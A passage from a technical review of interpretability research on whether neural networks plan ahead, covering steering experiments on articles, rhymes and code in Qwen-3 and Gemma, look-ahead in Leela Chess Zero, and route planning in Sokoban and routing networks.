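More of the effect was direct in Chinese, where the choice of measure word similarly depends on the noun. A measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen used ten sentences that each called for a different measure word. They weakened the features for one sentence's noun and strengthened those for another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. With the other features frozen, the effect was about half as large. Hanna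 and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun can promote them directly.

### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

A model might store "an accountant" as a single expression that spans several tokens. It could then write "an" without planning, just as it could write the first token of "Colosseum". Hanna and Ameisen reply that their models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored expression. This is reasonable, but 1 is the only number in the task that takes "is", so the models could have learned that pairing separately.

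Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, provide stronger evidence by inventing nouns that the models had never seen. They studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families. They first searched the models' input token vectors for a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. They trained a classifier on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". Across the three models, it classified 129 of 132 exceptions correctly, so it had learned more than spelling.

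Kim and Lee then generated 500 random vectors that statistically resembled those of real words. They removed the sound direction **d** from each and added back a chosen amount, α:

vector for the invented noun = random vector without **d** + α**d**

They put the invented noun into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and asked the models to translate it into English. As α increased from a value typical of consonants to one typical of vowels, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an". The noun never appeared in the models' training, so they can't have stored an expression containing it. However, the noun was already in the prompt, so this experiment shows only that the models can fit an article to a noun they have been given.

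A second experiment used Wikipedia passages in which the model had to anticipate the noun. Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the activation just before the article to the later activation from which the model predicts the noun. They used this map to find the sound direction at the earlier position. Changing the activation along that direction switched 84% to 90% of the articles at the best layer in each model.

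This second result is weaker evidence that the noun determines the article. Kim and Lee inserted averages from examples with "a" and examples with "an", and these averages may have set the article directly. They also used test sentences where the model already had a clear preference and had correctly predicted the article and noun, so the results show that small models can choose "an" in some contexts, but not how often. This is compatible with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models on Hanna and Ameisen's prompts.

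### Steering couplets towards another rhyme

In "an accountant", the planned noun comes immediately after the word it influences. Couplets test planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, to avoid well-known verse that the models might have memorised. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the lines' final vowels and consonants matched.

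The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of cases, or 80% if only the vowel had to match, as in "craze" and "page". After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit," while the 4-billion-parameter model wrote "A love that grows beyond all doubt," which doesn't rhyme.

As the previous section described, the larger Qwen-3 models seem to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the features that signal an approaching line end after only three tokens of the second line. All but the smallest model then produced a rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes a model produced several, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the sign of these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even though they had selected couplets that originally rhymed. This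 suggests that the models retrieve a rhyme when a line seems about to end, as an improvising model would.

Qwen-3 represents a rhyme in parts, with separate features for the vowel and final consonant of a word like "stayed". To test for planning, the researchers changed these features at the end of a couplet's first line, multiplying the original rhyme's features by −3 and those from another couplet by 7. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if only the vowel had to match.

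Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because the features affect a word several tokens later. But these features represent the sound of a word already in the text, so changing them, like replacing "fright" with "fear", would also change the rhyme picked by a model that improvises. Forward planning in this experiment may therefore mean only that the model keeps a rhyme available and uses it when the line ends.

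Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than randomly sampled unsteered lines did. In the two smallest models, they diverged no earlier. Backward planning requires such changes in wording, but the new words might not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

### Swapping the beginnings of the lines

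The researchers therefore compared how well the original and steered wording supported the new rhyme:

1. The model writes one second line without steering and another while steered towards a new rhyme.
2. The researchers remove the last word from both lines.
3. The model completes each line while the researchers steer it towards the new rhyme, and they count how often it produces that rhyme.

Suppose the original line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" and the new rhyme is with "light". A model that prepared for the new rhyme might write "Hope flickers faintly in the", which "night" completes easily. "Night" fits less easily after the original beginning, "Hope flickers where the shadows". If the model prepared this way, the steered beginning should lead to the new rhyme more often than the original beginning does.

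The models produced the new rhyme about equally often from both beginnings. When the researchers stopped steering but kept the steered beginnings, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words written under steering often suited the original rhyme too. The original beginnings led to the original rhyme almost every time, but this comparison is misleading because the researchers had selected couplets that the models rhymed successfully.

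Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 plans rhymes forward but shows no strong backward planning. In the two largest models, the steered beginnings supported the new rhyme slightly better and the old one slightly less, which is the expected direction.

Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, which removes the first line, gave a more positive result for Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model strongly, which could have hidden a small benefit from better preparation. Steering also failed to produce the new rhyme in most lines, and the model wouldn't be expected to prepare for a rhyme it hadn't planned. However, shared themes may have inflated the regeneration scores. Together, the two tests are compatible with some preparation close to the rhyme, but give little support to the idea that Qwen-3 builds the whole line around it.

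### Steering stories towards a word

A minority of the couplets showed signs of planning a few words ahead. In some lines ending "in the night", a feature promoting "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase. Hanna and Ameisen collected such features and amplified them to three, five or seven times their usual strength while the models continued short fragments of children's stories, where the models were unlikely to be planning already.

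In one story about a girl named Mia, the original continuation was "She saw a cat and started to follow it". Amplifying "night" changed it to "She saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases the model wrote a phrase that led up to the chosen word rather than only inserting the word.

The researchers judged the outputs by three criteria:

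- A program checked whether the chosen word appeared.
- A Claude Sonnet model judged whether the text was coherent up to that word. It agreed with the researchers on 80% of 100 examples, and most of its errors were failures to notice incoherent text.
- The researchers judged by hand whether the preceding words had adapted to the chosen one. They checked 100 examples per model, using only outputs that had passed the first two tests and had changed before the chosen word appeared. They didn't use Claude's judgments on this point because they found them unreliable.

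Larger models more often both produced the chosen word and adapted the words before it, but their text was no more coherent. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs met all three criteria. Results also varied with steering strength. When it was too high, the models inserted the word where it made no sense or just repeated it.

This is some evidence that a representation of a later word can change the words just before it, but the distance is short. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may promote familiar phrases that end in the chosen word. "In the night" would then come from a learned association between "night" and the words that often precede it. That would still meet their condition for backward planning, but a model could do it without being able to plan a whole sentence that leads to an unfamiliar ending.

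### Why planning might grow with scale

Hanna and Ameisen think backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must represent the later word and also learn how that word constrains the text before it, which differs from task to task. The features that connect a noun to its article don't help the model choose the middle of a line of verse. A model may therefore first learn simpler ways to reduce its prediction error. Always choosing "a" would be right for 77% of the nouns in their dataset, so learning when to use "an" improves predictions fairly little. On this account, planning develops task by task, starting with tasks that are common and easy.

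Another possible reason is that training always supplies the correct preceding text, a practice called *teacher forcing*. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) proposed this explanation in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* and tested it on a simple path-finding problem, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the end of one path, and the model must write out the path from the centre to that end.

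Only the first step requires looking ahead, because every later point has just one connection leading onward. During training, the model always sees the correct previous point, so it can find the next one by looking it up in the list. Once it has learned this shortcut, it no longer learns how to find the whole path from the later steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the first step alone gives it too little to learn from. Their models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the right path no more often than chance (one time in five when there are five paths).

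The same kinds of model did far better when they learned to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Even models trained from scratch could solve the task this way, so they were capable of representing a solution. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training also helped on some of the easier graphs.

The comparison with "an accountant" holds only partly, because predicting "a" where the training text has "an" still counts as an error. Teacher forcing only means that the model doesn't also have to continue from the wrong word.

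Next-token training doesn't always prevent models from looking ahead, either. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), models memorised the connections of one large graph during training instead of getting them from a prompt. They could then find the first step of paths they had not been trained on, in some cases with 100% accuracy, even when their path training covered only first steps. The difficulty of finding the first step therefore depends partly on whether the model has memorised the graph or gets it from the prompt.

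Other training methods can still improve performance on tasks that need foresight. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several steps ahead in its activations before choosing a token, and trained those steps to predict the tokens that actually followed. This method substantially outperformed ordinary next-token training on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning task. However, the results don't show that the trained models choose earlier words in the way Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires.

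Hanna and Ameisen found that the base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", but much worse at choosing "is". They attribute this to the training data, since "an" is common in ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Their experiments don't vary teacher forcing separately from model size and data. To test its effect, researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without practice at continuing their own text, then repeat the noun interventions on both.

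## Planning and improvisation in Gemma-2-2B's code

If models learn to plan one task at a time, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest, results from couplets and articles can't show how common planning is in other tasks. Measuring that requires a procedure that can search any text for plans without first guessing which later word the model is planning. Nainani and colleagues built one and ran it mainly on short Python programs generated by Gemma-2-2B. Code is useful here because an early choice often restricts what can follow, and because automatic tests can check whether an altered program still works.

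### Two criteria and four labels

The procedure uses sparse autoencoder features, each with its own direction **d**. The researchers apply two criteria to determine whether a feature already concerns a later token when the model is about to write the next one.

To test a feature for the first criterion, *future-token encoding*, the researchers multiply **d** by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. The feature meets the criterion if the later token is among the highest-ranked tokens, which in their examples means the top ten.

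The second criterion, *precursor influence*, requires an intervention. The researchers subtract a multiple of **d** from the residual stream **h** at the feature's layer and position, then let the model continue:

new **h** = **h** − α**d**

The feature meets this criterion if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later token also changes, and the later token disappears from the output. The two criteria lead to four labels:

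| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Planning | The feature meets both criteria for a later token that isn't in the prompt |
| Improvisation | The feature points to a later token, but suppressing it has an effect only just before that token |
| Neither | The feature doesn't point to any later token |
| Can't say | The later token is already in the prompt, or suppression turns the output into nonsense |

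### Finding the earliest moment

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives about 43 million combinations of feature and position. (The researchers put the figure at 4.2 million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) They narrow the search in five steps:

1. They find a circuit for the next token. They estimate each feature's effect from its activation and from how sensitive the token's probability is to that activation. They then keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction when they set all other features to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
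2. They keep the features that point to a later token, and group those at the same layer and position that point to the same one. A group has about 50 features on average.
3. They suppress each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. For the groups that pass, they work backwards to the earliest feature whose suppression still removes the later token. They treat this as the moment when the plan begins.
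5. They test the remaining features just before the later token to identify improvisation.

### Sorting pairs by their second element

The programs come from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of 974 short Python tasks with tests. One task asks for a function that sorts pairs such as ('English', 88) by their second value. The instruction-tuned Gemma writes:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

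Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value of a pair. Without the part after the comma, the function would sort by subject name.

When the model is about to write the comma, a feature at the word "sorted" in the first layer (layer 0) already points to the "1" eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppress this feature, the model writes a closing bracket instead of the comma and ends the function, so "1" never appears and the program fails its tests.

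This program has a longer chain of requirements than a couplet. The expression `x[1]` needs the `lambda` that defines `x`. The model has to supply that `lambda` as a second argument, which needs the comma. However, the researchers don't change anything in the middle of the chain. The model may have just learned that "sorted" is followed by a comma in tasks that mention a second value.

The three conditions also make the result look stronger than it is. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place for "1", so the second and third conditions follow from the first. The experiment shows that the feature affects the choice between a comma and a bracket, but not that it has a separate effect on "1". To test for a separate effect, the researchers could suppress the feature, keep the comma in the text, and see whether the model still writes "1".

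### From a formula to a recursive call

Another task is to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The fifth is 35. The model's code handles the smallest cases first, then returns the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`.

Nainani and colleagues report that the model is already planning the "2" in this formula when it writes the first bracket. They trace the plan to a layer-0 feature at the word "find" in the prompt "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number." When they suppress this feature, the model instead writes `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`. This version only adds 1 at each recursive step, so it wrongly returns 5 for the fifth tetrahedral number.

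The feature at "find" can't represent a plan for this particular formula, even though the new code is coherent and follows a different strategy, as one might expect if the model had lost its plan. At "find", the model hasn't yet read the word "tetrahedral". Another task in the study begins with the same words, up to and including "find", but involves finding tuples whose elements are all divisible by *k*. Since a model's activations depend only on the text so far, the feature must be equally active at "find" in both tasks, and the second doesn't require *n* + 2.

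Suppressing the feature can still affect the formula, because later positions read from "find" and a large change there may alter how the model interprets the instruction. At most, the feature holds information that is often useful in tasks like this, which would be implicit planning.

The feature at "sorted" is harder to dismiss, because the whole task comes before that token. Even in layer 0, attention could have brought in information from "second value". The feature might represent the word "second", or a general association between sorting and list positions, rather than a decision to write "1".

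It is also not entirely clear which feature the researchers suppressed in the tetrahedral example. They describe it as pointing to "2", but their appendix lists the suppressed token as "1". If the appendix is right, the label under their rules would be "can't say", because "1" is already in the prompt. The appendix entry may be a mistake, since the altered code contains two 1s.

### A better example from a later layer

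In a third task, the model has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, such as 321 from 1, 2 and 3. It begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before it writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 is associated with "sort". When Nainani and colleagues suppress this feature, the model begins with `max_num = 0` and writes a loop that finds the largest single digit.

This is stronger evidence than the tetrahedral example, because the model has read the whole task and the feature is in a much later layer, where its direction is easier to relate to the output. It resembles the "accountant" case. But Nainani and colleagues suppress the feature immediately before the word that changes, so the feature might be promoting "digits" directly. They report no test for direct effects like the one Hanna and Ameisen ran.

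### Results on 60 tasks

The researchers selected tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved and analysed the first 60, although their appendix gives the number as 120. They classified the model as planning on 13 tasks and improvising on 11. They gave the other 36 neither label and don't break down the reasons.

They also report that the model switches between planning and improvisation within a single task, sometimes from one token to the next. They don't explain how they combine these results into one label for the whole task. The 13 planning tasks are therefore examples that met the criteria, and 13 out of 60 isn't an estimate of how often Gemma plans.

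The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the labels were unrelated to the base model's success, a difference this extreme would occur less than 2% of the time. But the planning tasks may simply be harder. For instance, a longer program has more places where the base model can fail and where the procedure can find a plan.

Nainani and colleagues also often found planning when they ran their procedure on the base model. In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features pointing to both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(*n* − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. In the digits task, the base model planned for "max" and never sorted the list. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

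The tetrahedral result may have a simpler explanation. The incorrect formula contains a minus sign and the correct one doesn't, so making minus signs less likely could have been enough to change the answer. The comparison also relies on autoencoders trained only on the base model, which may describe the instruction-tuned model less accurately.

### Improvisation on the carrot couplet

Nainani and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned model the couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned "rabbit". Gemma completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They ran the procedure at each word before "habit" and found no features that met both criteria.

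They then inspected the roughly 26,000 features in the circuit for "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et" and another to expressions of compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that pointed to "habit" affected the output only at the last step, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. The line also suggests improvisation, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but does little to prepare for "habit".

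Nainani and colleagues describe improvisation as a working hypothesis. Jacopin likewise treats improvisation in the base version of the same model as inferred from a lack of evidence for planning. A plan could exist but be missing from the 60% circuit, or be spread over features that don't individually point to a rhyme.

### What the criteria miss

The rule that the next token must change is less restrictive than it sounds, because researchers can repeat the search at every token. If a plan affects only the fifth word of a line, the search can detect it when the model is about to write that word. The requirement that a token *between* the next token and the later one also changes is a more serious problem. "An accountant" has no such token, so it could never count as planning, even though the causal evidence for it is some of the best in any open model.

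The criteria also miss goals that don't correspond to a single token. "Use the closed formula" is a plausible plan for the tetrahedral task, but the procedure can detect it only through a stand-in such as "2". Even the features for a one-word plan may not correspond to the expected token. In their Spanish task, Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for planned nouns such as "pulpo" (octopus) fire on the English word, so a test restricted to the Spanish token might miss them.

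Excluding tokens already in the prompt avoids mistaking copying for planning, but programs constantly reuse names and keywords. In the divisible-tuples task, suppressing features for "for" removed that word from the rest of the line, but the case was labeled "can't say" because the prompt contained "for". The exclusion also leaves some clues in the prompt. The sorting prompt never includes the digit "1", but it asks for the "second value", which is at index 1.

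Accidental matches are another concern, since the procedure compares thousands of features with every later token. The researchers found that some features met both criteria even though only one of their ten highest-ranked tokens appeared later and the others seemed unrelated to the task. Jacopin ran a similar test on every active feature to measure how common such matches are in verse. In a poem given to Gemma 2 2B, 0.28% of the features at mid-line positions matched the coming rhyme, compared with none at the line breaks. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 2.06% at mid-line positions and 1.02% at the line breaks. Some features will therefore match a later word even at positions with no special role in planning.

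Nainani and colleagues report no random-feature controls. These controls matter particularly for suppression, because even zeroing random features did some harm in Hanna and Ameisen's control. Nainani and colleagues go further than zeroing and subtract directions, with coefficients of 60 to 100 in their published examples. They don't give the features' normal activations for comparison.

The most informative control would use features from the same circuit. The procedure's first step selects features for their effect on the next token, so suppressing them is likely to change that token whether or not they represent a plan. In the sorting task, the researchers could suppress equally large groups of features at "sorted" that belong to the circuit but don't point to "1". If the model still closed the bracket, the link to "1" would be irrelevant. Rejecting nonsensical output can't replace this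 control, because `sorted(marks)` is valid code that a slightly disrupted model could easily write.

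## Moves that depend on later moves in chess and Sokoban networks

In a board game, the rules determine which moves depend on which. Giving away a knight may be correct only because it allows checkmate two moves later, and a chess program can confirm this. An experimenter therefore knows in advance which later move to look for in the activations, and can test whether the first move changes when the later one stops working. The clearest cases in text had no such chain of dependent steps, since "like" prepared directly for "rabbit" and "an" for "accountant".

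Most of the networks in these experiments take a board or a map as input and output a move. They are not language models and never learned from human writing. Experiments on them can show that a neural network is able to base a present choice on later ones, but not whether language models do the same.

### A knight sacrifice that depends on a rook

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network that proposes moves with a search over possible continuations. The researchers tested the network without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen within a single run. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own activations, as a token does in a language model, but every square can read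 from every other.

One of their positions goes as follows, counting each player's turn as a separate move:

1. White moves a knight to g6.
2. Black captures it with a pawn, the only possible reply.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

The knight move is White's only winning move, so moving the rook to h4 immediately can't be checkmate. The rook move is checkmate only after the pawn captures, and the pawn can capture only if there is a knight on g6. These two requirements give the checkmate a dependency depth of two.

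A network might still find the knight move without looking ahead, if similar sacrifices often work. To make this less likely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and removed those that a much smaller chess network could solve. They kept a puzzle only if the smaller network gave each of the winning player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line of play. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Because look-ahead is especially useful in these positions, the results are little evidence of how often Leela relies on it in ordinary play.

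### Patching the square of a later move

Activation patching needs a second version of each position in which the combination fails. A program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but barely changed the smaller network's probability for it. From these it chose the candidate that changed the smaller network's move probabilities least overall. In the knight example, the altered square is h6, on the same file as the rook's destination.

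The researchers then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activation of one square at one layer with its activation from the altered position. They measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct first move, which had probability *p*:

log odds = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

In the early layers, h6 mattered most, because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, g6 mattered most, because Leela scores a move using the squares where the move starts and ends. In the layers between, h4 mattered most, where the rook would land two moves later.

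The same pattern appeared across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

Information stored at the later move's square thus affects the choice of the first move, as backward planning requires. Hanna and Ameisen's other condition, that the same representation also causes the later output, can't be tested here. Leela processes every position from scratch, so nothing it computes before the knight move remains available when it chooses the rook move.

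### The attention heads that connect the moves

If the choice of the knight move depends on information at h4, attention has to carry that information to g6. Jenner and colleagues found that one head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. They set to zero only the entry that lets information move from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

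Zeroing this one entry reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The connection is therefore crucial in a minority of the puzzles, and other parts of the network presumably perform a similar function in the rest.

Other heads appear to work out what a piece could do from its new square. For example, 29 "rook heads" attend mostly along the lines on which a rook can move. The researchers stopped these heads, or the equivalent heads for knights and bishops, from carrying information away from the third move's destination. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In 60% of puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log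 odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

A probe could also predict where the third move would land. It compared the activation **h** at each square *y* with the activation at the first move's destination *t*:

probability that the third move lands on *y* = softmax over *y* of (**h**_yᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* **h**_t + *c*)

The probe learned the matrices *U* and *V* and the number *c* during training. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such high accuracy is possible only because the puzzles have one clear line of play. The probe is weaker evidence of planning than the ablations, but it indicates that the square holds information about which move comes later, as well as about the pieces already there.

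### Whether the moves in between matter

The opponent's capture is the middle link in the knight example, but patching the square of the opponent's reply didn't have a comparably large effect. This is hard to measure in the 83% of puzzles where the first two moves end on the same square, but the result held in the others. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Their experiments therefore demonstrate one look-ahead link, from the third move to the first, although the rules of chess create a longer chain in these positions.

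Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. He labelled each puzzle with one digit per move, using the same digit for moves that land on the same square. In an "11223" puzzle, the first two moves share a square, the next two share another, and the fifth lands on a third. Patching the fifth move's destination had a strong effect in these puzzles but almost none in "11233" puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, but better than in a random network.

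Influence from a more distant move doesn't establish a longer chain of dependent steps. In five-move puzzles, L12H12 seems to carry information to the first move's destination from the destinations of both the third and fifth moves. The fifth move could therefore affect the first directly rather than through the third. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change the fifth move's representation while holding the third's at its original value, which Cruz's main experiments don't do. Probes could read some information about the second and fourth moves, but a distinct second or fourth move didn't play a significant direct role in any group of puzzles. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

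He also examined 609 puzzles where Leela was almost evenly split between two first moves. Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one line and that later moves in those lines influence which first move it chooses.

### When Leela looks ahead but plays another move

A network can also represent the right continuation and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move it would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

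They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination still affected the probability of the correct first move, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Leela has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

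Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually preferred a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore steered its activations at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve about a third of those it hadn't solved at any layer. The steering may therefore make Leela play more aggressively in general, as well as letting it play solutions it had already found. It caused 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

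This makes negative results harder to interpret. Leela may represent the right line but still play the wrong move, and a test that scores only the final move would miss that representation.

### Reading and editing routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A box three squares from its target has to pass through the squares in between, and pushing one box too early may block another.

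Three studies examined a network called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving levels, and didn't give it a model of what each move would do. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Unlike Leela, it's recurrent, meaning it keeps activations from one move to the next, so it can keep a plan while carrying it out.

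Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the picture of the board. Plotted on a map of the whole level, the activation probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

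To test whether these routes guide the agent, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. Each probe has a vector **w** for every possible answer, and they added the relevant vector to the activation **g** at a square:

new **g** = **g** + **w**

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with an average of 27.8% for vectors from random probes. When the edits concerned a box's route, the rates were 80.6% with the chosen vectors and 4.1% with the random ones.

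The researchers' edit specified only the first step of the long route, so the network worked out the rest itself. But that edit could have caused the first step directly, and the researchers reapplied the "never" edits at every step. The success rates therefore show that the representations guide the route, but they don't isolate the effect of a later square on the first move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels instead of purpose-built ones. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. To change a box's direction, they raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen level α and set its scores for the other directions to zero. For a probe with weights **p**, the first part of the change to an activation **h** is:

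new **h** = **h** + max(0, α − **h**·**p**) × **p**/‖**p**‖²

The edits succeeded in 49% of cases on average, or 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. They tended to fail when the new direction would have trapped the box. Once the edits stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan. One explanation the researchers offer is that the rest of the grid still held information that contradicted the edit, which would make it hard to change a long plan by editing it at only one point.

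### How the network extends a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the routes without probes. The network's activations are arranged in channels, each with one value for every square, and many channels stand for a direction. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right.

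The researchers identified 59 such path channels and erased what these had stored from earlier steps, leaving the network to recompute them from the latest view of the board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, but by only 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels. The path channels are therefore much more important than the others for keeping a plan from one step to the next.

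Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend the routes. In a corridor of four squares, A to D, with a box on A and its target on D, the box must be on C before it can reach D, so a kernel working backwards from the target marks a push to the right on C. The same kernel then marks B, because the box must be there before it can reach C. Another kernel works forwards from the box, and the two partial routes meet. If a wall blocks the way, the network places negative values there. The kernels spread these values back along the route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.

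This is the best evidence in any of these studies of a chain of requirements, because each application of the backward kernel corresponds to one link in which a step requires another step first. The same weights also appear to build routes of different lengths. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level, although this was a single demonstration. They found similar kernels in four other networks they had trained separately.

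The evidence for the chain still comes largely from inspecting the weights. A direct test would block one link in the middle of a route, without changing the activations at the box, the target or the first square, and check whether the first push changes.

### Extra time before the first move

If the network builds its routes step by step, the routes should improve when it has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. Over those runs, the routes they decoded predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

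Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that giving the network six extra steps of computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. On levels that it solved only with this extra computation, the network running without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra computation thus changed early moves that the network couldn't undo.

The network also gains time on its own by making the agent walk in circles, mostly near the start of a level. The decoded plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. A network that had only memorised which first move suits which kind of level would gain little from delaying.

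Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to search, meaning comparing complete plans and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues think it strongly resembles a search from both ends that extends several routes at once. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigns a value to each competing plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in this way. Even without searching, the network could follow a chain of requirements by improving one plan until it works.

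### Future stops on a delivery route

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (September 2026), Askari, Teymourian and colleagues used a test that leaves the immediate options unchanged. They studied networks that look for short tours through a set of points, choosing one point at a time. Two networks, AM and POMO, mostly followed a fixed geometric pattern, sweeping round the map in one direction. In a third, LEHD, probes could read several of the points it would visit later.

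The researchers took LEHD's two most likely next points, *a* and *a′*. They forced it to choose the less likely one, *a′*, and recorded the route it then took. Returning to the original choice, they steered the representations of the points that came two to five steps ahead on that route, without directly changing *a* or *a′*. They measured how far this moved LEHD's preference towards *a′*, where *z* is a point's score:

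shift = [*z*(*a′*) − *z*(*a*)] with steering − [*z*(*a′*) − *z*(*a*)] without steering

They report that representations of future points influence LEHD's decisions, based on comparisons with random directions and with points from other future steps. This is better evidence of look-ahead than an edit to the first step would be. But points that come soon after *a′* are often close to it, so steering their representations may just have made LEHD more likely to choose points in that part of the map.

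Even if LEHD looks ahead, no step in its route is required for another, because it can visit the remaining points in any order. The researchers also steered all four later steps together, so the result can't show whether one later step affects the choice through another.

### Silent reasoning in a language model that plays chess

One chess study did use a language model. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to reason in "latent thoughts" before naming a move. At each reasoning step, the model feeds its last activation back in as the next input instead of writing a word. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% but didn't improve the quality of the moves.

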